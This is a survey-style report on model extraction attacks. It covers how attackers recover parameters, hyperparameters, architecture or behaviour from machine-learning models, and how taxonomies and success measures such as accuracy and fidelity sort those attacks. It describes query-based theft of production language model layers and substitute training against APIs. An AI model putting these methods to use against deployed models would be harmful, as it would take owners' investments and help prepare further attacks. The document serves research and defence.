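# Classifying model extraction attacks by goal: stealing parameters, hyperparameters or behaviour, and the role of the success measure

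## What model extraction is and how its success is measured

A model extraction attack, also called model stealing, uses access to someone else's machine-learning model to learn the values inside it, to find out how its owner trained it, or to build a copy that behaves like it. The model under attack is the target model, and the copy that the attacker trains or reconstructs is the substitute model. The earliest attack, by Lowd and Meek in 2005, worked on simple linear classifiers. Most of the literature dates from 2016 or later, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models from the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained these models in their own accounts as stand-ins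 for a victim's.

### What a paid query returns

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. Training sets the numbers inside the function so that its outputs fit a collection of examples. Good examples, computing time and skilled staff cost money, so many owners keep the finished model on their own servers and sell its outputs through an interface, usually charging per query. A query is one input sent to the target model together with the output that comes back, and the query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may send. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per thousand queries to a customer's model, and BigML charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand.

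Interfaces vary in how much they return for each paid query. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels. From least to most informative, an interface may return only the most likely label, that label with the model's confidence in it, the scores of the top few labels, the scores of all labels, or the logits, which are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. For example, an image classifier might have logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox". The softmax function raises e to each of these powers and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A label-only interface would return just "cat". The logits contain slightly more information than the probabilities, since logits of 3, 2 and 1 would give the same three probabilities.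 Some classifiers also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the answer.

The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when they used only the model's labels, without its confidence scores.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some interfaces return the natural logarithms of a few of these probabilities. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a log probability of 0 means certainty and that more negative numbers mean less confidence. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log probabilities, along with a setting that lets customers raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens, to recover the whole last layer of two OpenAI models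 for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Providers now differ in whether they return log probabilities. OpenAI's API reference lists them among the additional outputs a customer can request. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes its interface for software written for OpenAI's models, marks the same request as "Ignored". Google's position is less clear. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

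Besides querying a model, some attackers measure the power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing of the machine that runs it. Most surveys count these side-channel attacks as extraction too. Copying the model file off a server is different, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes it as direct theft.

### What the attacker is after

The most obvious motive for model extraction is money. An attacker with a good enough copy can stop paying for queries, or offer a rival service without bearing the development costs. Jagielski and colleagues call this theft, and contrast it with reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. That attack might use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. For example, a spammer might alter a few words so that a filter lets a message through. Such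 alterations are much easier to find on a copy the attacker can inspect freely than on a remote service that charges for every query.

A copy can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues worked with a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the model directly would have taken around 800,000 queries. Instead, they extracted a copy with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from it. The results looked the same as those from the original model.

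So what is there to take? A small model makes the possibilities easier to see. Imagine a spam filter that looks at two features of an e-mail, the number of links (x₁) and the number of words in capitals (x₂), and computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here p is the probability that the e-mail is spam, and the filter labels it spam when p is above 0.5. This kind of model is called logistic regression. Suppose training ended with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and β = −3.

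Those three numbers are the model's **parameters**, the values it learned in training. An attacker who sees p can compute them. Taking ln(p / (1 − p)) undoes σ, so each query gives one linear equation in w₁, w₂ and β. An e-mail with no links and no capitals returns 0.0474, which converts to −3, so β is −3. An e-mail with one link and no capitals returns 0.1192, which converts to −2, so w₁ is 1. An e-mail with one capitalised word and no links returns 0.2689, which converts to −1, so w₂ is 2. A model with d features takes d + 1 queries, however many e-mails the owner trained on. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a range of logistic regressions, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and put the cost on Google's platform at under ten cents. In exact recovery attacks like this one, the attacker computes the target's own values, as far as its outputs determine them, without training a substitute.

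**Training hyperparameters** are settings that the owner chose before or around training. To arrive at w₁, w₂ and β, the owner's software minimised

loss + λ · R(w),

where the loss measures how badly the filter fits the training e-mails, R(w) grows with the size of the parameters, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets the balance between the two. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, made λ the object of an attack. Owners may well want to keep it secret, because finding a good value usually means training the model many times over. But λ appears nowhere in the formula for p. It influenced the three parameters, and no query returns it. The batch size (how many examples the software processes at each step) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) are hyperparameters of the same kind.

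The **architecture** is the model's structure. The filter's architecture is hardly worth stealing because it has only two inputs, one weighted sum and one σ. A neural network's architecture includes the number, type and width of its layers, and can be the result of many expensive experiments. Researchers don't all distinguish architecture from hyperparameters in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, put the type of model under "hyper-parameters".

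The last thing an attacker can steal is **behaviour**, the pairing of every possible input with the target's answer. A copy of the behaviour need not share anything else with the target. For example, a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, could label an e-mail spam if it has two or more capitalised words, one capitalised word and at least two links, or no capitalised words and at least four links. This tree has no w₁, yet it gives every possible e-mail the same label as the filter does. To anyone who can only see labels, the two are functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every possible input. Attackers usually copy behaviour by substitute training, in which they send inputs to the target, record its answers, and train a new model on the pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is known more generally as distillation, and engineers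 often do it with permission.

### Scoring recovered values

When an attacker has recovered numbers, the natural test is to compare them with the true ones. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the most common measure is the absolute difference between the stolen value and the real one. Wang and Gong prefer the relative estimation error,

ε = |λ̂ − λ| / λ,

in which λ̂ is the attacker's estimate. Their choice makes sense given that they tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. An absolute error of 0.01 would be negligible at the top of that range, while at the bottom it is ten times the value itself. For several regression algorithms they got relative errors below 0.0001.

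In a neural network, many different sets of weights can describe the same function, and no number of queries can tell them apart. For example, in the common type of network that uses ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling all the weights and the bias going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out of it doesn't change any output. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. Comparing the weights directly could therefore score a perfect extraction as a failure. To avoid this, Carlini and colleagues first look for the linear transformation that best lines up the recovered matrix with the real one, and then compute the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. On six openly available language models, the error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for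 a matrix of random starting weights.

The other way round the complication is to compare outputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the largest gap between the raw outputs of the target and those of the recovered network, over all inputs in a given region. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) has a relative version. There the target f and the recovered model f̂ count as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

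|f̂(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is still a test of exact recovery, but it already looks at what the model does and no longer at the numbers inside it.

### Scoring copied behaviour

For behaviour, three measures dominate. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, set out formulas for them. Take N test inputs x₁ to x_N with true labels y₁ to y_N, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

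Accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)].

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose the target spam filter and three copies of it each label ten e-mails. The first five are spam (S) and the other five are not (N). The target gets eight right and wrongly flags the last two as spam.

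| E-mail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | | |
| Target | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | S | S | 80% | |
| Copy A | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | 100% | 80% |
| Copy B | S | S | S | S | S | N | N | N | S | S | 80% | 100% |
| Copy C | N | N | S | S | S | N | N | N | N | N | 80% | 60% |

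Copy A is the best spam filter of the three because it departs from the target on e-mails 9 and 10, which the target misclassifies. Copy B reproduces the target, including its mistakes. Copy C is as accurate as the target and Copy B, but it makes its two mistakes on other e-mails, so it disagrees with the target on four of the ten. Four is the most that two models with 80% accuracy can disagree on, since both must be right on at least six. Whenever the target is imperfect, no copy can reach 100% on both measures, which is why Jagielski and colleagues describe the two aims as in conflict.

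A fidelity score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement twice, once on test data resembling the training data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole space of possible inputs. One of their copies of a small neural network, made with 1,112 queries, agreed with the target on 98.17% of the test data and on 94.32% of the uniform points. The score also depends on what counts as agreement. If the target gives "spam" a probability of 0.9 and the copy gives it 0.6, their labels match even though their probabilities differ. To measure such differences, Tramèr and colleagues also computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In this example it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

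Comparing individual answers works poorly for language models because they can phrase the same reply in many ways. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative that compares the perplexities of the original model and the copy. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability.

The third measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that also change the target's answer. Write x′ᵢ for the slightly altered version of xᵢ. Then

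Transferability = (number of x′ᵢ that change both models' answers) / (number of x′ᵢ that change the substitute's answer).

If an attacker alters 50 e-mails, 40 of them change the copy's answer, and 30 of those 40 also change the target's, transferability is 30/40, or 75%. The calculation excludes the ten that did not change the copy's answer. Researchers have not agreed on how to make the altered inputs, which limits comparison between papers.

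All these scores should be reported with the number of queries the attack used. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, lists query count with accuracy and fidelity as the dominant metrics. Since larger models generally take more queries, Oliynyk and colleagues recommended in the 2023 survey dividing the number of queries by the number of parameters. By that measure, stealing the spam filter took one query per parameter, while Lowd and Meek's attack, which used only labels, needed at least 11.

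### A warning about names

The original papers use several names for fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues call it "extraction accuracy", which is the most confusing name because Copy B then has an extraction accuracy of 100% even though it mislabels two e-mails in ten. Others call it agreement, similarity, label prediction match or approximation accuracy. Some papers also use "fidelity" to mean something else. Carlini and colleagues use it for functional equivalence on all inputs, which is much stricter than agreement on a test set. In *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* it means R², a statistic for how well the copy's numerical outputs track the target's. In this report, fidelity always means the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

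### By what should attacks be sorted?

The three-query attack on the spam filter recovers the parameters, so the copy also has 100% fidelity and the same accuracy as the target. The attack could be classified under any of the three. Copies A, B and C might all come from the same training procedure with the same query budget, yet they would look like the work of attackers with different aims.

Researchers classify model extraction attacks in different ways. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, sort mainly by mechanism, separating query attacks from side-channel attacks regardless of what they extract. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides attacks on behaviour by whether the attacker has suitable data to send or must synthesise it. Jagielski and colleagues sort by how closely the copy has to match the target. Oliynyk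 and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, sort first by what the attacker takes, and consider accuracy, fidelity and transferability only for attacks that take behaviour. These differences raise the question of whether an attack's category should depend on what the attacker set out to get or on how success is measured.

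## Sorting attacks by what they take

The broadest classification by goal comes from the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. Jagielski and colleagues had already sorted attacks by how the copy performs, but they covered only nine attack papers and only attempts to copy the behaviour of neural networks. Oliynyk and colleagues wanted to cover the whole field, including attacks on decision trees and regressions, and attacks that produce no copy. An attacker who learns the batch size used in training, for example, has no substitute model whose accuracy or fidelity could be measured, so their scheme starts with what the attacker takes.

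### Exact properties and approximate behaviour

The survey has two main objectives, which divide as follows:

- Stealing exact model properties
  - learned parameters
  - training hyperparameters
  - architecture
- Stealing approximate model behaviour
  - the same level of effectiveness as the target
  - consistency with the target's predictions
    - on real data
    - on adversarial data

An exact property is a value the target really has, and an attack succeeds if it recovers that value exactly or very closely. Architecture is a separate property mainly for neural networks, since most other types of model have a fixed structure and vary only in their training hyperparameters.

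An attacker who steals behaviour may want either the same level of effectiveness or prediction consistency. One who wants the same effectiveness needs a model that does the target's job equally well, to use without daily caps or fees. Copy C of the spam filter would be good enough, even though its mistakes differ from the target's. The copy can even be a different type of model. An attacker who wants prediction consistency needs the copy to give the target's answer on every input, including those the target gets wrong. On real data, that means a copy like Copy B, and on adversarial data it means that inputs crafted to fool the copy also fool the target.

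Oliynyk and colleagues say they generalised the measures used by Jagielski and colleagues "from concrete metrics to the goals". This lets them cover cases where the usual measures don't apply. For example, one attack they list under level of effectiveness copies a recurrent network (a type of network for sequences) that predicts numbers. There are no right or wrong labels to count, so the comparison uses R², which measures how well numerical predictions fit the data. The target scored 0.899 and the copy about 0.85.

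The categories overlap in what the attacker ends up with. An attacker who recovers all of a model's parameters and knows its architecture also has its behaviour. The survey lists such attacks under parameters.

### Why the asset matters to an owner

The best argument for sorting in this way is that the owner loses something different in each case.

According to the survey, Amazon and Microsoft let cloud customers either supply their own hyperparameters or have the server search for good ones, which takes longer and costs more. The services don't reveal the values they find. A customer who can work them out from the finished model could pay for the search once, on a small part of the data, and then supply the values themselves, which is cheaper. Wang and Gong add that the algorithm an owner uses to find the values may also be a trade secret.

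An attacker who steals an architecture can train it on other data for another task. Behaviour is the hardest of these assets to protect, since customers pay for the answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) that an interface that hides the parameters still exposes behaviour that took large investments in data, computation and engineering. All of these losses also matter legally. In their 2025 review of attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model has leaked can no longer rely on that protection.

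The assets also differ in what an attacker needs to get them and in what an owner can do about it:

| Asset | What the attacker needs | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Queries and knowledge of the architecture, or physical access to the hardware | Noise added to inputs; redundant layers that make the weights harder to recover |
| Training hyperparameters | The architecture and parameters, or queries and a large collection of example models | Lacking for some learning algorithms |
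| Architecture | Queries and a large collection of example models, or side-channel access | Changing the structure of the deployed model |
| Behaviour | Queries, and inputs to send | Altered outputs; monitoring of queries; watermarks |

The first three rows depend on one another. Wang and Gong's method for finding the regularisation strength needs the model's parameters, and most methods for finding the parameters need the architecture. An attacker who starts with only queries would therefore have to steal the architecture, then the parameters, and then the regularisation strength, while one who only wants behaviour needs none of these steps. It isn't clear that anyone can do all three steps for a large modern network. Duddu and Vijay Rao's framework rates such combinations highly, but Oliynyk and colleagues object that the query-based architecture attack has only been shown on convolutional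 networks (a type common in image recognition), which none of the equation-solving attacks targets.

A defence for one asset can be useless for another. Xu and colleagues protect the architecture of an image classifier by training a smaller, shallower network to do the same job and deploying it instead. An attacker who measures the machine's electromagnetic emissions would learn only the replacement's structure, but the replacement still answers queries, so its behaviour is as easy to copy as before. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence gives wrong answers to queries that look unlike normal use, which spoils the attacker's training data but leaves the structure unprotected. A defence against behaviour stealing only needs to lower the copy's fidelity until the copy is no longer worth having.

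Defences don't always match assets neatly, though. The survey's own table sorts defences by whether they detect or prevent attacks. Watermarks, which let an owner prove that a model is a copy, don't help if the attacker keeps the copy private.

### Which method reaches which goal

Oliynyk and colleagues then classify attacks by both goal and method. Equation solving recovered the spam filter's three parameters. Witness finding, which Lowd and Meek introduced, looks for pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and get different labels. Path finding maps a decision tree leaf by leaf. Weight recovery locates the inputs at which a network's ReLU units switch on or off. A meta-model is trained to predict another model's design from its answers. The sixth method is substitute training. The table below rearranges theirs as a grid and gives the number of papers they list for each combination.

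| Goal | Equation solving | Witness finding | Path finding | Weight recovery | Meta-model | Substitute training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hyperparameters | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | – |
| Parameters | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Architecture | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Level of effectiveness | – | – | – | – | – | 34 |
| Prediction consistency | – | – | – | – | – | 24 |

A number in a cell means that somebody has carried out an attack with that goal by that method on at least one type of model. For example, the 3 under equation solving in the parameters row covers logistic regressions, small neural networks and some support vector machines. The numbers don't measure how well the attacks worked or how many queries they needed, which varies a lot even within a row. Equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter, while Lowd and Meek's witness finding takes 11 or more.

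An empty cell means only that the survey found no such attack. Some cells will probably stay empty, since path finding only makes sense for trees. Others may be empty only because no one has tried those attacks yet.

One paper can appear in several cells. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues appears in four because it uses equation solving, witness finding, path finding and substitute training. A more recent attack by Carlini and colleagues would need two because it recovered both parameters and a detail of the architecture. To recover the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, they had to find the width of the models' internal representation, which was 1,024 numbers for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

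In the grid, substitute training is the only method in the two behaviour rows, and it appears in no other row. For attacks that rely on queries, dividing them into "exact properties" and "approximate behaviour" therefore gives the same two groups as asking whether the attacker trained a substitute. Classifying by goal adds more information among the exact properties, where one method can serve more than one goal, as equation solving does. But 50 of the 57 papers in the table describe attacks that steal behaviour.

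The survey treats side-channel attacks separately and sorts them by access, the physical or software signal they exploit, and what they take. All of them target the architecture or parameters. Attackers who observe only timing or cache use can recover just the architecture, while those with access to the hardware can sometimes recover the parameters as well.

### The sorting rules

Authors describe their attacks inconsistently, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to decide how to classify each one. They give their rules at the start of their chapter on query-based attacks.

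In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues classify an attack by what its method delivers, even if its creators label it differently. If researchers claim to steal behaviour but their method recovers the parameters, the survey lists the attack under parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues don't see this as contradicting the researchers, because a good parameter-stealing attack usually gives equivalent behaviour too. Conversely, Roberts and colleagues sent a target only random noise, trained a new network on its answers, and called this parameter stealing. The survey lists it as behaviour stealing because they trained a substitute and did not extract the target's own parameters.

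Attacks that steal behaviour are classified by their success measure. The goal is "level of effectiveness" if the measure is accuracy, and "prediction consistency" if it is fidelity or transferability. A paper that reports accuracy along with fidelity or transferability belongs to both groups. Roberts and colleagues reported accuracies from about 10% to 96%, so their attack is listed only under level of effectiveness. Eight of the 50 behaviour papers are listed in both groups, but a paper attacking the language model BERT is listed in just one, although it reports both accuracy and transferability.

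The success measure does not affect how attacks that steal exact properties are classified. The survey reports fidelity scores, often 100%, for many of the equation-solving and weight-recovery attacks, and still lists them under parameters. The three-query attack on the spam filter would also belong under parameters, whichever score its author published.

The survey's table also leaves out papers that only improve a known attack without carrying it out, and papers that steal a model only as a step towards another attack. The second exclusion probably makes the adversarial branch look smaller than it is, because it covers papers that steal a model in order to fool the original.

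One reason to infer an attacker's goal from the success measure is that authors often don't state the goal. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined for the 2025 review, only a small fraction explicitly defined what the attacker knew, could do and wanted, and some of those didn't follow their own definition in the experiments. For new work, the 2023 survey recommends that authors state a goal and then choose measures to fit it, and that those with no particular goal report all the measures that apply.

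### Sorting by mechanism instead

Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, mention the attacker's goals only as background. They sort attacks by the channel through which information leaves the model, and have five classes:

- query-based attacks, which use the model's inputs and outputs
- data-driven attacks, which they divide by whether the attacker has data like the target's training data, has other data, or has none
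- side-channel attacks
- gradient-based attacks, which use the signals that tell a model how to adjust its parameters during training, or estimates of them
- attacks specific to text, images or graphs

This arrangement makes it much easier to see where an owner should put defences. A company that sells access through the cloud mostly has to worry about queries, which it can limit and monitor. A company whose model runs on customers' phones has to worry about people measuring the device. In federated learning, where several parties train a model together without sharing their data, the risk comes from the updates they exchange. An attacker might steal the same parameters in all three settings, so a table sorted by asset puts these attacks in one row, even though the defences have almost nothing in common.

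However, the classes overlap badly. MAZE, an attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, generates artificial images, estimates gradients from the target's outputs on them, and trains a substitute. Zhao and colleagues discuss it under four of their five classes (query-based, data-driven, gradient-based and image attacks). The 2023 survey lists it only under level of effectiveness.

Sorting attacks by mechanism can also obscure what counts as success. Zhao and colleagues describe fidelity as particularly relevant to substitute training and to meta-model attacks. But a meta-model attack produces a description of the target, such as its number of layers, rather than a copy whose answers could be compared with the target's. For this reason, according to the 2023 survey, the results of meta-model attacks aren't comparable with those of other query-based attacks.

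Sorting by asset is also difficult because people disagree about what belongs to a model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, by Zhao and colleagues, sorts attacks by whether they take functionality, training data, or the prompts that companies write to guide a model. It puts the recovery of parameters and architecture under functionality, while the main division in the 2023 survey separates the two. It also counts the extraction of training data as model extraction, on the grounds that the data is the source of what the model learned. Oliynyk and colleagues treat that as a different kind of attack.

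The more serious problem with the 2023 scheme is that it groups too many different attacks together. Liu and colleagues compare six attacks on language models that return only text. All six train a substitute on the target's answers, so the 2023 table would put them all under one method and at most two goals. Liu and colleagues instead sort them by stage: acquiring queries, interacting with the target, training the substitute, and evaluating it. The attacks all interact with the target in the same way but differ in what they do before and after. QEDKS, for example, starts from a few seed questions and expands them with follow-ups, while GAD takes its questions from a fixed pool and trains the substitute alongside a second model that judges its responses. Defences fit the same stages, since an owner can look for suspicious queries before answering, alter the answers, or test a suspect model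 afterwards.

The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues divides behaviour-stealing attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker knows. It distinguishes four kinds of data, three levels of detail in the target's outputs, and whether the substitute shares the target's architecture, which makes 24 combinations. They argue that only attacks with the same combination can be compared fairly. They reason that researchers can easily compute another measure for an existing attack, but that giving real data to an attack designed to work without it makes it a different attack. By that standard few of the 47 papers are comparable, since no combination has more than 11 papers and a quarter have none.

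A classification can record both the goal and the means. *SoK* describes each attack along six dimensions: its goal and the asset at stake, what the attacker knows about the model, what the model returns as its prediction, how the attacker gets explanations, what other data and knowledge the attacker has, and the query budget, including whether the attacker can adapt later queries to earlier answers. It treats two attacks as comparable only if they match on the dimensions relevant to their goal. This avoids choosing a single sorting principle, but it would spread the image-classifier papers over far more combinations than the 24 they already fail to fill.

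## Sorting attacks by how closely the copy must match

Jagielski and colleagues describe four degrees of closeness between the copy and the target, from identical weights down to equal performance on the task, and define each with a formula. This ties each category to its measure of success much more closely than sorting by what is stolen does, because the formula that defines the goal is usually also used to score the attack.

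### Four degrees of closeness

The strictest degree is **exact extraction**. Write O for the target, Ô for the copy and θ for the parameters. The attacker wants

Ô_θ = O_θ,

with the same architecture and every weight identical. Jagielski and colleagues call this definition a "strawman", because an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs can't achieve it for a ReLU network. Rescaling or reordering neurons changes the weights without changing any output, and so does adding a dead neuron, one that never switches on. The most the attacker can hope for is some member of the target's equivalence class, the set of all networks that give the same outputs.

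That class can be larger than these examples suggest. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden layers. Each neuron in the first layer switches on along some boundary in the space of inputs. If every second-layer neuron is off all along that boundary, the boundary can't be detected from the output, and the first-layer neuron's weights can vary to some extent without changing the output. They also built networks in which no pair of neighbouring layers has this freedom on its own, but the whole network does.

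**Functionally equivalent extraction** ignores the weights and requires only that

Ô(x) = O(x) for every x in X,

where X is the set of all possible inputs and O(x) is the full list of class probabilities. For example, a small network that computes σ(ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3) gives every e-mail the same probability as the spam filter σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), since no e-mail has fewer than zero links or capitalised words. The decision tree that matches all the filter's labels would fail this test because it doesn't reproduce the probabilities.

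**Fidelity extraction** asks for agreement on the inputs that matter to the attacker. The attacker picks a distribution D_F over the inputs and a similarity function S, which returns 1 if two outputs count as the same and 0 if they don't, and tries to maximise

Pr[S(Ô(x), O(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D_F.

**Task accuracy extraction** maximises

Pr[argmax Ô(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from D_A,

where D_A is the true distribution of inputs and their correct labels, and argmax picks the most probable class. The target doesn't appear in this formula at all. A model that the attacker trained without sending a single query could in principle score as well as any copy.

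Each degree of match guarantees the looser ones. Identical weights give identical outputs, and identical outputs give a fidelity of 1 whatever D_F and S are. A copy whose labels match the target's on 95% of inputs has an accuracy within five percentage points of the target's on those inputs, because their accuracy can differ only where their labels do. A looser match doesn't guarantee a closer one. Copy C of the spam filter is exactly as accurate as the target but agrees with it on only six e-mails in ten.

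The choice of D_F can change a fidelity score a great deal. Copy A disagrees with the target only on e-mails 9 and 10, so its fidelity is 80% if all ten e-mails are equally likely. If an attacker cares mostly about the messages that the filter misjudges, and gives those two a probability of 0.25 each, the copy's fidelity is 50%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest different distributions for different purposes. An attacker preparing adversarial examples would care about slightly altered inputs, while one attempting membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) would use natural data with its outliers. Realistic inputs make up a tiny part of X (most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise), so Jagielski and colleagues expect fidelity on distributions of such inputs to be much easier to achieve than functional equivalence.

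The function S determines how much of the output counts. Jagielski and colleagues use only label agreement, in which S is 1 when both models have the same most probable class, and they leave other choices to future work. Label agreement ignores confidence, but they say that membership inference benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence. An S that required the two probabilities to be within, say, 0.05 of each other would suit that use better.

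### Thieves and scouts

Jagielski and colleagues connect these goals to two motives, theft and reconnaissance. An attacker motivated by theft wants the value of the model without the expense of designing and training it, while one motivated by reconnaissance wants the copy to prepare for another attack.

Jagielski and Papernot (2020) propose in their blog post *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that thieves want accuracy and scouts want fidelity. A thief probably already has plenty of unlabelled data and wants to pay for as few labels as possible. A scout cares about the details of one particular model, including its mistakes. A functionally equivalent copy is even more useful to the scout, since its internal representations may reveal attributes of the input unrelated to the task the owner trained the model for.

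The pairing is sensible, but it is a proposal about what attackers would want, and it has exceptions. A company that has tuned its other software to a paid service's answers might want a replacement that gives the same answers, mistakes included, even though its motive is purely financial. Oliynyk and colleagues also divide attackers into those who want to use a copy and those who want to prepare further attacks on the target, but their first group includes attackers who steal a novel architecture to build a better model for a different task. Neither accuracy on the target's task nor agreement with its answers would measure what those attackers gain.

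### How far the two goals conflict

Accuracy and fidelity conflict only on inputs that the target gets wrong, where a copy can be right or agree with the target but not both. A thief would prefer Copy A of the spam filter, which corrects the target's mistakes, and a scout would prefer Copy B, which repeats them. If the target's accuracy is a, the copy's accuracy and fidelity on the same inputs can add up to at most 1 + a. For the spam filter, a = 0.8, so the maximum is 1.8. Copy A (accuracy 1, fidelity 0.8) and Copy B (accuracy 0.8, fidelity 1) both reach it, while Copy C (accuracy 0.8, fidelity 0.6) totals 1.4.

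Accuracy and fidelity differ little as goals when the target is a good model and the data is ordinary. One of the targets that Jagielski and colleagues attacked was an image classifier with 97.36% accuracy, so a copy with perfect fidelity to it would be less than three points short of perfect accuracy. An attacker who trains a good substitute for such a target will score well on both measures, whatever the motive. The two goals differ more on unusual inputs, where the target is wrong more often. Attackers preparing adversarial examples are interested in exactly those inputs.

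### Where earlier attacks fall

Jagielski and colleagues apply their scheme to earlier attacks. Their functionally equivalent extraction category includes Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues' attack on decision trees, and an attack by Batina and colleagues that recovers a neural network's weights from the power consumption of the chip running it. They list Knockoff Nets, which trains a substitute on the target's probabilities, under task accuracy. An attack that Papernot and colleagues used to craft adversarial examples comes under fidelity, and Copycat CNN comes under both.

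Every attack that aims for functional equivalence uses a technique made for one type of model, whereas attacks that aim for accuracy or fidelity usually use general-purpose learning.

Even in this scheme, the published measure doesn't always decide the category. Batina and colleagues reported their copy's accuracy and how far its weights were from the real ones, but not its fidelity, so Jagielski and colleagues couldn't compare the two attacks on that measure. They still class Batina and colleagues' attack as functionally equivalent because of what its method is meant to achieve. Their table also has no separate entry for equation solving. It lists the linear models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked only under active learning, with accuracy and fidelity as the goals, while Oliynyk and colleagues list equation solving under parameters.

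Several later papers have adopted the two motives, theft and reconnaissance. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) applies them to models that work on networks of linked items, such as social networks or molecules. In that paper, an attacker motivated by theft wants a copy as accurate as the target, and one motivated by reconnaissance wants a copy that agrees with the target on any input. Taken literally, agreement on any input is much closer to functional equivalence than to fidelity on a chosen distribution.

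But Shen and colleagues sort their six attacks by whether the attacker knows the links between the items sent to the target, and by which of three kinds of output the target returns, not by motive. They report accuracy and fidelity for each attack, and say that a copy should ideally have both. For one target, trained to classify medical papers in a citation network, the copy had an accuracy of 0.877 and a fidelity of 0.906 when the target returned its internal representation of each paper. When the target returned only a position on a two-dimensional map, meant for drawing the network, the scores were still 0.823 and 0.846. The two scores rise and fall together, as one would expect if both attackers use the same training procedure.

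*RADEP* (2025), which proposes a defence, lists saving on fees and preparing further attacks as motives for copying a model's functionality, and judges copies by both accuracy and fidelity. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), which studies the theft of models trained to resist adversarial examples, also adopts the distinction between accuracy and fidelity.

### Three limits on a close match

Jagielski and colleagues then ask how close a copy an attacker can hope to get, and offer three reasons for pessimism.

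Some networks give almost nothing away to queries. To build one, start with a bump made from three ReLU units:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

T is zero up to a, rises to (b − a)/2 halfway between a and b, falls back to zero at b and stays there. Take k of these bumps, one for each of k input features, and scale each to a height of 1. Add them up, subtract k − 1, and pass the result through one more ReLU. The output can only be above zero if all k features are inside their intervals. (The published formula divides T by b − a, which leaves each bump only ½ high, so the network would always output zero for k of 2 or more. Doubling the bumps repairs the proof.)

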